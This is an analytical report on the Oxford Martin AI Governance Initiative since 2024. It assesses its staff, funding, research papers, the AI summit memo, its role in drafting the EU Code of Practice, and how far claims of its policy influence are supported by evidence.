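# The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative: Track Record and Policy Influence Since 2024

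## What the initiative is and how its influence can be judged

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is a research programme at the Oxford Martin School, the part of the University of Oxford that houses research programmes on large global problems. Its researchers study how governments, companies and international bodies can regulate and oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The School launched AIGI on 4 September 2023, two months before the first intergovernmental AI summit, held at Bletchley Park, and announced it in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical metals* (2023). AIGI's task was to anticipate the risks of AI and to help decision-makers write national and international regulation.

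Influencing policy was therefore part of AIGI's purpose from the start, and AIGI and the School have since claimed a good deal of influence. Most public accounts of it come from AIGI and the School themselves, so it matters who vouches for each claim.

### People and research areas

Two Oxford professors direct AIGI. Robert Trager, a political scientist who works on international relations, came to Oxford from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to AIGI's profile page *Robert Trager*, he is also International Governance Lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a separate research organisation, and a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Maike Osborne, Professor of Machine Learning, joined the Oxford Martin School in January 2015 to lead research on technology and employment, according to AIGI's profile page *Maike Osborne*. Outside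 computer science, she is probably best known for forecasting with Carl-Benedikt Frey that almost half of jobs were at risk of automation.

AIGI sorted its 2024 work into five areas: the regulation of frontier AI, international governance, AI governance in China, the effects of new technologies on society, and technical AI governance. AIGI's *Technical AI Governance* defines the last of these as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. For example, if a government wants to regulate companies that train very large models on rented chips, someone has to work out whether a cloud provider can tell, without reading a customer's data, that the chips are training a model. If the provider cannot, even a well-drafted rule is hard to enforce.

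AIGI's core staff is small, and affiliates far outnumbered employees in 2025. Of the 32 people on its people page that year, four held staff posts: the two directors, the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez and the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo. The rest were research affiliates (15), doctoral affiliates (six), and visiting fellows or senior advisers (seven). AIGI also employed the postdoctoral researcher Marta Ziosi and took on two more postdocs, Rivka Mitchell and Isaac Friend, that autumn.

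An affiliate is someone with a formal tie to AIGI whose main job is often elsewhere. The *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) introduced eleven new affiliates. Patricia Paskov was a fellow at the research organisation RAND, Tim Rudner taught statistics at the University of Toronto, and Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, the government-backed review of the science of AI risk. Two of the visiting fellows, Allan Dafoe and Joslyn Barnhart, worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose regulation AIGI studies. Such a wide network gives a small programme access to many institutions, but AIGI may have had little to do with an affiliate's achievements.

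### Funding and the Technical AI Governance Programme

AIGI's best-documented funding is a March 2025 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long-standing interest in risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) lists the grant as £4,251,555, about $5.4 million, over four years. It is for creating a technical AI governance programme within AIGI, and it supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. It is not general funding for AIGI's international and regulatory work, though that work overlaps with the technical programme in practice.

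AIGI launched the Technical AI Governance Programme that same month with Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. The *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025) set out a plan to support four to eight doctoral students a year and hold two conferences annually. Seven students arrived in autumn 2025: Mauricio Baker, Michael Chen, Sergey Ichtchenko, Lucas Irwin, Avi Semler, Chandler Smith and Evžen Wybitul. According to AIGI's *Why TAIG?*, each student has one supervisor from engineering or computer science and another from governance, policy or law. Suggested topics include governing computing infrastructure, auditing systems without exposing private data, and protecting AI systems from theft or attack. In summer 2025 AIGI also ran a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The organisers accepted 64 of the 80 submissions as posters.

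Other funders pay for particular pieces of work. South Korea's government supported a report on digital rights that AIGI wrote with the British think tank Demos. *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* advertised a joint studentship between AIGI and the AIMS CDT, a doctoral centre backed by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder. The studentship would start in October 2026 and be supervised by Osborne and Trager.

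Training people is a slow way to affect policy. The students who began in 2025 are unlikely to finish before about 2028, so AIGI's record of influence to date cannot include anything they go on to do in government or industry. The same is true of a newer scheme for political scientists and other social scientists. AIGI's *Call for Applications* (2026) offers 15 to 20 of them monthly online teaching about AI, a conference in Oxford in October 2026, and the chance to apply for small research grants afterwards.

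### What AIGI counts and what the School claims

In *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), AIGI counted nine reports, eight online workshops and nearly 100 talks by Trager that year. The number of reports matches AIGI's *Publications*, which lists eight items dated 2024, and its *International AI Governance* page, which lists a ninth. The workshops covered topics such as the future of the AI summits and the role of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks). The only source for the number of talks, roughly two a week, is AIGI's own count.

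This is a busy year for a programme with a handful of staff. But these counts only measure activity, and a group could publish nine reports that no official reads. *Governing AI for the public good*, an impact statement the Oxford Martin School published on 30 January 2026, goes well beyond these counts and makes four claims about what AIGI does.

The School says AIGI is shaping global debates, with "agenda-setting research" that informs policy discussions in the UN, EU, UK and US, but it names no paper or discussion. Informing a discussion is also a very easy standard to meet, since an official who only skims a report before a meeting could count as informed by it.

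The School also claims that AIGI is "translating research into regulation". As evidence, it says that affiliates hold senior roles at the EU AI Office, at the UK AI Safety Institute (which the government had by then renamed the AI Security Institute) and in work on international standards and codes of practice. An outsider can at least look up such roles, although the School names nobody. But holding one doesn't show that a person's research has shaped regulation, because a former AIGI researcher in a government office might work entirely on other people's ideas.

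The School also credits AIGI with strengthening international coordination on AI safety because it is "one of the few organisations combining governance expertise with in-house technical capacity". This description of AIGI's make-up is close to the wording on its own *About* page. It may well be true, but it does not identify any governments that coordinated better as a result.

The last claim is the most specific. According to the School, AIGI influenced the agenda of the Global AI Summit by holding an "officially designated pre-summit dialogue" in India. AIGI had already reported in its autumn newsletter that it held the closed-door event in New Delhi with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, and that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology designated it a Pre-Summit Event. The participants included the Indian government's Principal Scientific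 Adviser, Ajay Sood, and Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the ministry. So AIGI had the attention of people close to the summit, but this doesn't show that the agenda changed, and the School published its claim before the summit had met.

### Five stages of influence

The four claims mix different kinds of influence. Publishing a paper, having a minister's adviser attend a meeting and getting a sentence into a regulation are all commonly called influence, but they differ greatly in importance. The table separates five stages and follows an invented case through them, in which a university group proposes that any company training a very large AI model must keep an unaltered copy for two years so that investigators can examine it after an accident.

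| Stage | What has to be true | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The work is available to read | The group posts its paper online |
| Reaches officials | People in government read it or hear its argument | An author presents the paper to a ministry's AI team |
| Cited | Officials refer to it in a document of their own | The ministry's consultation paper has a footnote to it |
| Adopted | A decision contains what the work recommended | The final regulation requires companies to keep a copy for two years |
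| Changes the outcome | Without the work, the decision would have been different | The ministry had planned no such requirement until it read the paper |

Suppose instead that the ministry's lawyers had drafted the two-year rule months earlier, and an official added the footnote because a respectable academic source would help defend it. The first four rows of the table would not change. The paper would still be in the consultation document and its recommendation would still be in the law, but the group would have changed nothing, or at most made an existing plan a little easier to defend. An outsider could not tell which of the two had happened by comparing the paper with the regulation.

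Influence does not always pass through the stages in order. A researcher on secondment (a temporary posting to another body, such as a government office) can put an idea into a draft without anyone publishing or citing it. The stages describe how much influence is being claimed, and a missing citation does not by itself disprove that officials adopted an idea.

### Why a changed outcome is hard to show

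Officials who work on AI hear similar advice from many groups. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes a mission of producing analysis for decision-makers and developing people who can fill gaps in expertise, which is close to AIGI's account of itself. If four groups all recommend the two-year rule and the ministry adopts it, each can truthfully point to the match between its paper and the regulation. But no single group was necessary, because the ministry would still have heard the same advice from the other three. Adding up the credit that each group claims would therefore greatly overstate their combined influence.

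Even a single paper can be hard to credit to one institution. AIGI published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which has 29 authors. Researchers' affiliations also overlap. Trager holds posts at both AIGI and GovAI. Ben Bucknall, a doctoral student and AIGI affiliate, was until recently both a research scholar at GovAI and a technical adviser at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. If the Institute adopted one of his ideas, AIGI, GovAI and the Institute could all list it in their annual reviews.

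Some advice leaves no public trace. According to his AIGI profile, Trager "regularly advises government and industry leaders", but the profile doesn't name them. Such confidentiality is normal because officials speak more freely when they know that nobody will publish the conversation, and the New Delhi dialogue was presumably closed for the same reason. But the more confidential the advice, the more outsiders have to rely on the adviser's account of its effect.

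### Three grades of evidence

Claims at any stage can rest on better or worse evidence, and three grades are enough to sort most of what exists on AIGI.

The weakest grade of evidence is AIGI's own statements, including those made by the School. AIGI is a good authority on its own staff, events and publications, and an invented secondment would be easy to expose. It is a much poorer authority on what officials thought of its work, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. Second-hand praise belongs in this grade too. In its autumn 2025 newsletter, AIGI wrote that Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU AI Office, "reportedly" called its workshop at ICML the highlight of her trip to Vancouver, but AIGI is the only source for the compliment.

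An official mention, in which a government or international body names the work or the person in its own document, is stronger evidence. For instance, on its page *Robert Trager*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists Trager as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures, which establishes his membership. The same page says he regularly advises government and industry leaders, but that sentence matches AIGI's profile word for word. The OECD evidently reprinted a biography, so the page adds no evidence that he gave such advice. Because one official page can contain both grades of evidence, each claim on it needs checking separately.

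The strongest grade of evidence is a traceable change in an official text. Ideally, an early draft lacks a provision, a dated submission proposes it, and a later draft includes it in recognisably similar terms. An official note crediting the submission would strengthen the case. It also helps to check the other submissions, because the case is much weaker if many organisations proposed the same thing. Such evidence can establish that officials adopted a proposal and make it likely that the submission changed the outcome, but it cannot quite rule out that officials would have made the same change without it.

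These standards favour work that can be traced in public documents. Other documents can cite a published report, but text that a researcher drafts inside a ministry goes out under the ministry's name. The best public evidence of that researcher's influence will often be an official record of the post, which proves access to the drafting but doesn't show what the researcher did with that access.

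## Research papers and their use in policy documents

Three of AIGI's published papers contain ideas that officials could plausibly have used. All three are about checking whether frontier AI developers are following the rules.

### Proposals for checking on AI developers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which AIGI published in March 2024, proposes four roles for companies that rent out computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and many developers rent them from these cloud providers. As securers, the providers would protect models and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would note which customers use very large amounts of computing power. As verifiers, they would check what customers tell the regulator, and as enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the rules.

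A provider could do some of this with information it already holds for billing. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the chips run at 40% of that speed on average. The job uses about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so this job would be about three times the threshold. Billing records alone would not show whether the chips were training one model or answering millions of users' questions. The provider would also need technical signs of the type of work, but it would not have to read the customer's code or data.

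Before the paper came out, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who train very large models. The paper uses that order as a case study. AIGI therefore cannot take credit for the American record-keeping plan, though the verifier and enforcer roles in the paper went further than the order. President Trump dropped the plan when he revoked the order in January 2025.

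*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) catalogues unsolved research problems and describes three ways technical work can help governments: showing where they need to intervene, judging whether a proposed measure would work, and designing ways to enforce rules or prove compliance. Its intended readers are technical researchers and their potential funders. Governments can't adopt a list of open problems as policy, so any effect on policy would probably come later, through the research the list encourages.

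AIGI's 2025 workshop at ICML featured some of that research. According to AIGI, eight of the accepted papers were selected for short talks, and the four invited speakers included Lucilla Sioli of the EU AI Office and Cozmin Ududec, who heads research on the science of evaluations at the UK's AI Security Institute. These officials work on testing AI systems, but their attendance doesn't show that they used any of the papers.

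*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led by the doctoral affiliate Ben Harack, analyses several possible agreements between states and ways to verify them. Two rival governments might both want to limit the size of AI training runs, but each may refuse to sign an agreement if it suspects that the other would carry on in secret. Each may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, where they could learn how its best models work. An agreement's political feasibility can therefore depend on whether states can check compliance. The leading AI powers have not concluded such an agreement, so the report has had no treaty text to influence.

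Other researchers have used Harack's report, however. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites it alongside several other proposals for international agreements on AI. That citation raises the report's academic citation count, but it comes from people who work on the same subject and doesn't show whether governments have used the report. If a diplomat copied a verification method from the report into a confidential draft, the count would not change. Broad surveys such as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also tend to collect more academic citations, since researchers often cite a survey in their introductions just to show that a field exists.

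### Citations in the International AI Safety Report

A citation in a government-commissioned document is better evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 1,000 references, several of them linked to AIGI.

The clearest case is *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, which AIGI published in November 2024. The references seem to follow the order of the text, and this one comes between a book on the architecture of global AI governance and an article on whether one central institution would work better than many, so it probably supports a general point about international institutions.

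The report also cites *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at AIGI, among papers on compute thresholds. These rules apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Ord's argument matters for them because models increasingly gain ability from computing power used while they answer questions, which a training threshold does not count.

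A third reference is to a paper by Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and two colleagues on the difficulties of testing AI agents. They presented it at AIGI's ICML workshop in July 2025, and the Safety Report cited it seven months later. Two other cited works, on outside scrutiny of AI companies, have Trager, Bucknall or Ziosi among their many authors, but AIGI shares any credit for them with other institutions.

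These citations are poor evidence that officials came across AIGI's papers and found them useful, because some of the researchers cited also helped write the Safety Report. Stephen Clare, a co-author of *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, was one of the report's two lead writers. Malcolm Murray, another co-author, led a chapter, and Paskov belonged to the writing group. Experts who write reviews often cite their own work, and this is not improper when the work is relevant.

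A citation in the Safety Report shows that AIGI's work reached a document written for governments, but it is not evidence that any government adopted that work. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped run its secretariat. However, the writers had full discretion over the content, and they made no specific policy recommendations.

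### The memo on the future of the AI summits

A memo on the AI summits allows a much closer test, because it makes specific recommendations and governments have since held two summits and planned two more. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, advised governments on how to run the series after Bletchley and Seoul. AIGI released it on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors included Henry de Zoete, who had led the UK's work on Bletchley as the prime minister's AI adviser. Organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed the memo, so at least some officials knew the thinking behind it.

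The authors worried that, because each host chose its own topics and guests, a summit series that began with the dangers of frontier AI could easily drift towards whatever the next host cared about. Nobody was responsible for following up earlier promises. The authors wanted the summits to stay focused on advanced AI because no other international forum specialised in it. The table compares their six recommendations with events up to August 2026.

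| Recommendation | What followed | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosting:** leading AI countries bid and vote two years ahead, with regions taking turns | Switzerland (2027) and the United Arab Emirates (2028) came forward as hosts by February 2026 | Partial |
| **Secretariat:** a small core team stays on from one summit to the next | The secretariat remained ad hoc | None |
| **Participation:** a core group of countries and companies handles advanced AI, and a wider group discusses AI in the public interest | The series grew, without this division | None |
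| **Agenda:** three successive hosts plan together under a multi-year roadmap | Hosts still set their own agendas, though the 2028 host will co-chair in 2027 | Slight |
| **Frequency:** a summit every year, with smaller technical and ministerial meetings in between | New Delhi came 12 months after Paris, and Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi | Partial |
| **Links to other bodies:** regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes | Swiss organisers want to avoid duplicating UN work | Slight |

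The memo came too late to change the Paris summit much. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a GovAI article by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues from the month before, reported that France had already planned five tracks, on subjects including culture and the future of work, and had invited about 90 countries. Safety was still covered within the track on trust. But *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, described the summit as a turn from the caution of earlier meetings to "boosterism".

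New Delhi is a fairer test of the recommendations' influence, since India had a year to consider them. The Indian government organised the summit around three guiding principles, or "sutras", and seven themes, or "chakras" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The final declaration concentrated on national sovereignty and wider access to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticised the declaration for having no mechanism to track voluntary commitments. None of this resembles a summit built around a core track on advanced AI. The Oxford Martin School credits AIGI with helping to set the agenda in New Delhi, but the agenda did not follow AIGI's most detailed public advice on the subject.

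AIGI's own researchers reached a similar view of the series. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that it still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. They welcomed the wider participation but again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and extra technical meetings. Because AIGI had an incentive to report progress on its own recommendations, this admission is more credible than most of its statements about its influence.

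### Whether the memo changed how governments choose hosts

The choice of hosts is the strongest sign that the memo may have influenced policy. Switzerland's president announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and the United Arab Emirates the 2028 one (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). This gave the 2028 host about two years' notice, as the memo recommended. The memo had proposed a more ambitious timetable, with three hosts in place within six months.

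However, the idea of naming hosts early predates the memo. Dennis and colleagues, including Trager, pointed out in January 2025 that governments at Bletchley had lined up both Seoul and Paris as hosts. The practice then lapsed, and a month before the Paris summit nobody had announced the next host. The memo may have encouraged governments to revive the practice, but they already had their own precedent and an obvious practical reason, since a host needs time to raise money and invite heads of government.

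Switzerland also became host in a different way from the one the memo proposed. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss government had expressed interest before New Delhi and had finalised the financing a month earlier, so it seems to have volunteered rather than won a vote. The memo reserved hosting for a core group of leading AI countries, and its provisional list of 15 countries and the EU did not include Switzerland, so Geneva might not have been eligible if governments had followed the memo strictly. The alternation between Europe and Asia was not new either, as the first three hosts were the UK, South Korea and France.

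The match is slightly better on cooperation between hosts. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting its own, according to Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). This gives two successive hosts a reason to plan together, although the memo proposed that three share a roadmap. This too had precedents, as the UK co-hosted the Seoul summit after Bletchley and India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own.

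Switzerland has chosen its own theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two broad priorities, set out in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The office also plans preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Unlike these events, the memo's interim meetings would bring together a core group of countries to discuss technical progress and prepare decisions for the next summit.

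De Zoete, who co-wrote the memo, departed from its advice on timing. After the Paris summit, de Zoete said that summits should take place every six months, even if some were smaller or partly online, because companies were releasing new models so quickly. AIGI printed these remarks in the same newsletter that promoted the memo. An official seeking AIGI's advice in March 2025 would have found two different recommended intervals, and the gap before the Geneva summit will be longer than either.

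The secretariat is still an open question. *Collective Stewardship* (2026), the Global Network Initiative's account of a workshop with Swiss officials that May, says the officials were considering how to institutionalise the summit series without duplicating UN forums. If Switzerland sets up a lasting core team, the memo and its follow-up will be among the possible sources of the idea. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promised to do one of a secretariat's jobs in the meantime, by tracking what participants agreed at each summit and how far they carried it out.

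The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, also took up the case for a more formal summit series in a section of *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). But the ITU produced that report with AIGI, so the section is not independent support for AIGI's idea.

### The UN scientific panel and the US AI Action Plan

*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI: Balancing Rigor and Legitimacy*, which AIGI published on 2 May 2025, could have influenced the design of the UN's scientific panel on AI, but not the decision to have one. Member states had already committed to a panel in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. The UN General Assembly created the panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

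Its subtitle names the main difficulty in that design. Scientists chosen only for expertise might do rigorous work that many governments distrust, especially if most come from a few rich countries. National delegates would have more political authority but might weaken unwelcome findings. The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. This arrangement is meant to secure both expertise and political support, but anyone designing the panel would have faced the same trade-off.

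AIGI's submission on the US AI Action Plan is even harder to connect to a result. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI strategy should contain. AIGI says it recommended investing in infrastructure and computing power, basing governance on what AI systems can do, and carefully managing access to strategically important capabilities. The White House's July 2025 plan overlaps with all three recommendations. In it, the administration supported building data centres, testing frontier models for national security risks, and enforcing export controls on advanced chips more strictly.

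These ideas were common in Washington, however. President Trump had announced Stargate, a huge private data-centre project, the day after his inauguration, and the US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The White House also received more than 10,000 comments, many of them from companies and research groups with far closer ties to the administration. With so many comments on the same few subjects, the plan was almost certain to overlap with AIGI's three themes, whether or not anyone drafting it had read AIGI's submission.

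## Staff in official posts and advice given directly to governments

From September 2024 to July 2025, Marta Ziosi was one of 13 independent experts who drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. This work was much more directly connected to a legal text than any of AIGI's papers. Ziosi was on AIGI's staff at the time, as a postdoctoral researcher, rather than an affiliate.

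### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, but it does not specify which risks to look for or how to test for them. The Code was meant to fill in that detail. In its *Call for expression of interest* (2024), the Commission's European AI Office invited companies, campaign groups and academics to join the process and asked independent experts to volunteer as chairs of four working groups.

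Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote a draft, participants commented on it in meetings or in writing, and the chairs revised it. They published a second draft in December and a third in March 2025. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, criticism of the third draft led to a pause and further consultations with AI companies. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late, with 12 commitments, down from 18 in the third draft.

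Sources outside AIGI confirm Ziosi's role. The Commission's notice of 30 September 2024, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), lists her as a vice-chair of Working Group 2 and AIGI as her employer. She also signed the covering letter by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) in *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired Working Group 2, and the other vice-chair was Alexander Zacherl, who had helped build the research team at the UK's AI Safety Institute.

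Working Group 2 worked on identifying and assessing systemic risks. It had to decide which dangers a company should consider and which tests it should run, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Other groups worked on how to reduce the risks and how companies should manage them internally.

The chairs' main task was to synthesise other people's submissions, which left them a good deal of discretion. For example, several companies might want to test a model only before its release, while several campaign groups want them to repeat the tests every six months. Whoever writes the next draft has to choose one of these positions, find a compromise or leave the point vague. A vice-chair with firm views on good testing could influence many such choices.

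But the chairs could not change the AI Act. The AI Office proposed an initial list of risks. The Office and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, judged whether the finished Code was adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules instead.

The 13 experts also published their drafts jointly, so an outsider can't tell from the text which measures Ziosi proposed. One possible link to AIGI's own research is a meeting of experts on risk tiers, which are levels of danger that trigger stronger precautions. In its spring 2025 newsletter, AIGI wrote that the meeting "drew on, and fed into" processes such as the Code. But leading AI companies already used tiers in their safety frameworks, and the meeting drew on those too, so tiers in the Code would be poor evidence that AIGI had put them there.

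### Who signed the Code and what force it has

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. AIGI wrote in its autumn 2025 newsletter that "most major providers" have signed, which is fair for American and European companies, but the list does not include well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

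The Code is not binding, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), pointed out, but the obligations behind it are. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that a company can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code. A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

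These advantages have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, concluded from the requests that the AI Office expects a company to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, the AI Office is starting to use the Code as a standard even for companies that rejected it.

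An AIGI employee helped write a text that regulators now use, but it is much harder to say what would have been different without her. The AI Office would have appointed someone else, who would have worked with the same two colleagues and 1,000 participants on the same proposal, and the Code would probably have covered the same topics. She more likely affected the wording and strictness of particular tests.

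### Other official posts

People connected with AIGI have held several other posts, but there is less public evidence for these. Some held their government jobs before their connection with AIGI began.

| Person | Tie to AIGI when the post began | Official post | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Ziosi | Staff | Vice-chair for the Code of Practice, September 2024 to July 2025 | European Commission |
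| Leonie Koessler | Affiliate | Seconded expert at the European AI Office, announced December 2024 | AIGI |
| Claire Dennis | Affiliate | Strategy lead for the International AI Safety Report at the UK AI Safety Institute, announced December 2024 | AIGI |
| Robert Trager | Director (start dates not given) | Member of expert groups at the OECD, UNESCO and the UN | OECD for its own group, AIGI for the others |
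| Henry de Zoete | None | AI adviser to the UK prime minister until July 2024 | AIGI |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | None | Senior adviser to the UK science secretary, then vice-chair for the Code of Practice from September 2024 | European Commission |

Koessler was seconded to the office that was running the Code process. According to AIGI's 2024 year-end newsletter, she continued to work there on risk management and the regulation of general-purpose AI. So for part of the drafting period, AIGI had an employee among the independent experts and an affiliate in the office that oversaw them. AIGI does not say whether Koessler worked on the Code itself.

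Dennis's job was also close to her research. She led a workshop for AIGI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, on how countries could reach a scientific consensus about AI risks. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to reach one. But it made no policy recommendations, so even its strategy lead had little direct say over what governments did.

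Trager's expert groups are even further removed from decisions. Such groups have many members and advise an international organisation, which then advises its member governments. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair for the Code, was in the same OECD group as Trager. AIGI does not name the UNESCO or UN group or describe what Trager did in them.

De Zoete and Rajkumar came to AIGI after working in government. De Zoete led the creation of the AI Safety Institute and the work on Bletchley, left government in July 2024, and was a visiting fellow at AIGI by that December. Rajkumar co-founded the same institute as a government adviser. He was a doctoral student at Cambridge when the AI Office made him a vice-chair, and AIGI announced him as a visiting fellow in March 2025, after the third draft was out. Reed Schuler, who joined as an affiliate later that year, had worked for John Kerry, the US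 climate envoy. Former officials can teach researchers how governments make decisions and whom to call, which may well make AIGI more effective, but AIGI can't take credit for what they did before they joined.

The Oxford Martin School's claim in January 2026 that AIGI affiliates hold "senior roles" seems generous, and "relevant roles" would have been easier to defend. Ziosi's post was senior within the Code process, but she was an employee and her work on the Code had ended six months earlier. Koessler was a "seconded expert", a specialist's title that doesn't indicate authority to manage staff or approve policy. Dennis led the strategy for one report, which is a responsible job but much less senior than running the institute. AIGI had announced Koessler's and Dennis's posts 13 months before the School described such roles in the present tense.

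### The 2026 briefing to Parliament

In July 2026 AIGI advised UK parliamentarians on whether the country could rely on access to advanced AI. Trager and Amro Awad, an Oxford engineering professor and AIGI affiliate, led a team at Evidence Week, an event where the charity Sense about Science brings researchers and parliamentarians together.

The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only around 0.1%, or about one-fortieth of what it hosts. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and run it through a "control plane", the software that decides who can use which machines. If a company or its government cut off access through that software, British customers could be unable to use servers located in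 Britain.

The team made two recommendations:

- The UK should establish sovereign control over the computing infrastructure that critical national functions need.
- It should join other technologically advanced "middle powers", such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium to develop advanced AI, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus.

A day after the briefing, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report on science diplomacy, which similarly warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on allies for technology. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee cited recent American restrictions on Anthropic's newest models as an example and criticised the government for having no coherent strategy.

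The School says the committee's conclusions "closely echo" the Oxford research, but a briefing the day before publication is very unlikely to have shaped them, because a committee has to agree its report before publishing it. An earlier submission to the inquiry could have, but the School does not mention one. The American restrictions are a simpler explanation for the overlap, since they gave anyone working on the subject the same reason to worry. If ministers later proposed a CERN-like consortium of the same countries, that would be better evidence of AIGI's influence, because the proposal is much more specific than the warning.

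The event's format also limited what it could achieve. Wymes (2026), in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, explains that the team prepared to make its case in under five minutes, at one of six simultaneous stands in a room off Westminster Hall. MPs, peers and parliamentary staff came by, some well informed and others new to the subject. Wymes, who manages AIGI's programmes, thought the most valuable outcome was perhaps the relationships that began there, which is a more modest and more believable claim than the School's.

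### Work with the ITU and the New Delhi dialogue

Most of AIGI's private meetings leave little public record. For example, AIGI and Yale Law School jointly held an unofficial dialogue on regulation for technology companies from the US, the UK and China. AIGI's work with the ITU, the UN's digital agency, is better documented publicly.

Trager organised and moderated the first AI Governance Day at AI for Good, the UN's AI conference in Geneva, in 2024. A year later AIGI added three panels on AI safety to the main programme and held two workshops on secure and trustworthy AI. AIGI says officials from France, Japan and Singapore attended the workshops alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and European standards bodies. It also planned an online platform, with the ITU's support, where countries could share what they knew about AI security and compare their institutional needs.

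The most substantial product was *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, which both AIGI and the ITU's title page present as a collaboration. Publishing with the ITU is a much better way for AIGI to reach governments than its own website, particularly governments that have few AI specialists and already deal with the ITU. It is also a stronger form of support than a citation, because a UN agency put its name to the work. But the ITU's member states did not have to adopt or act on anything in the report.

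The 2025 New Delhi dialogue, which AIGI called "Science, Safety and Society", was officially labelled a Pre-Summit Event but had no public text. The participants included the Indian officials responsible for science and AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Amit Shukla, who worked on cyber diplomacy at the foreign ministry. Trager and de Zoete attended for AIGI.

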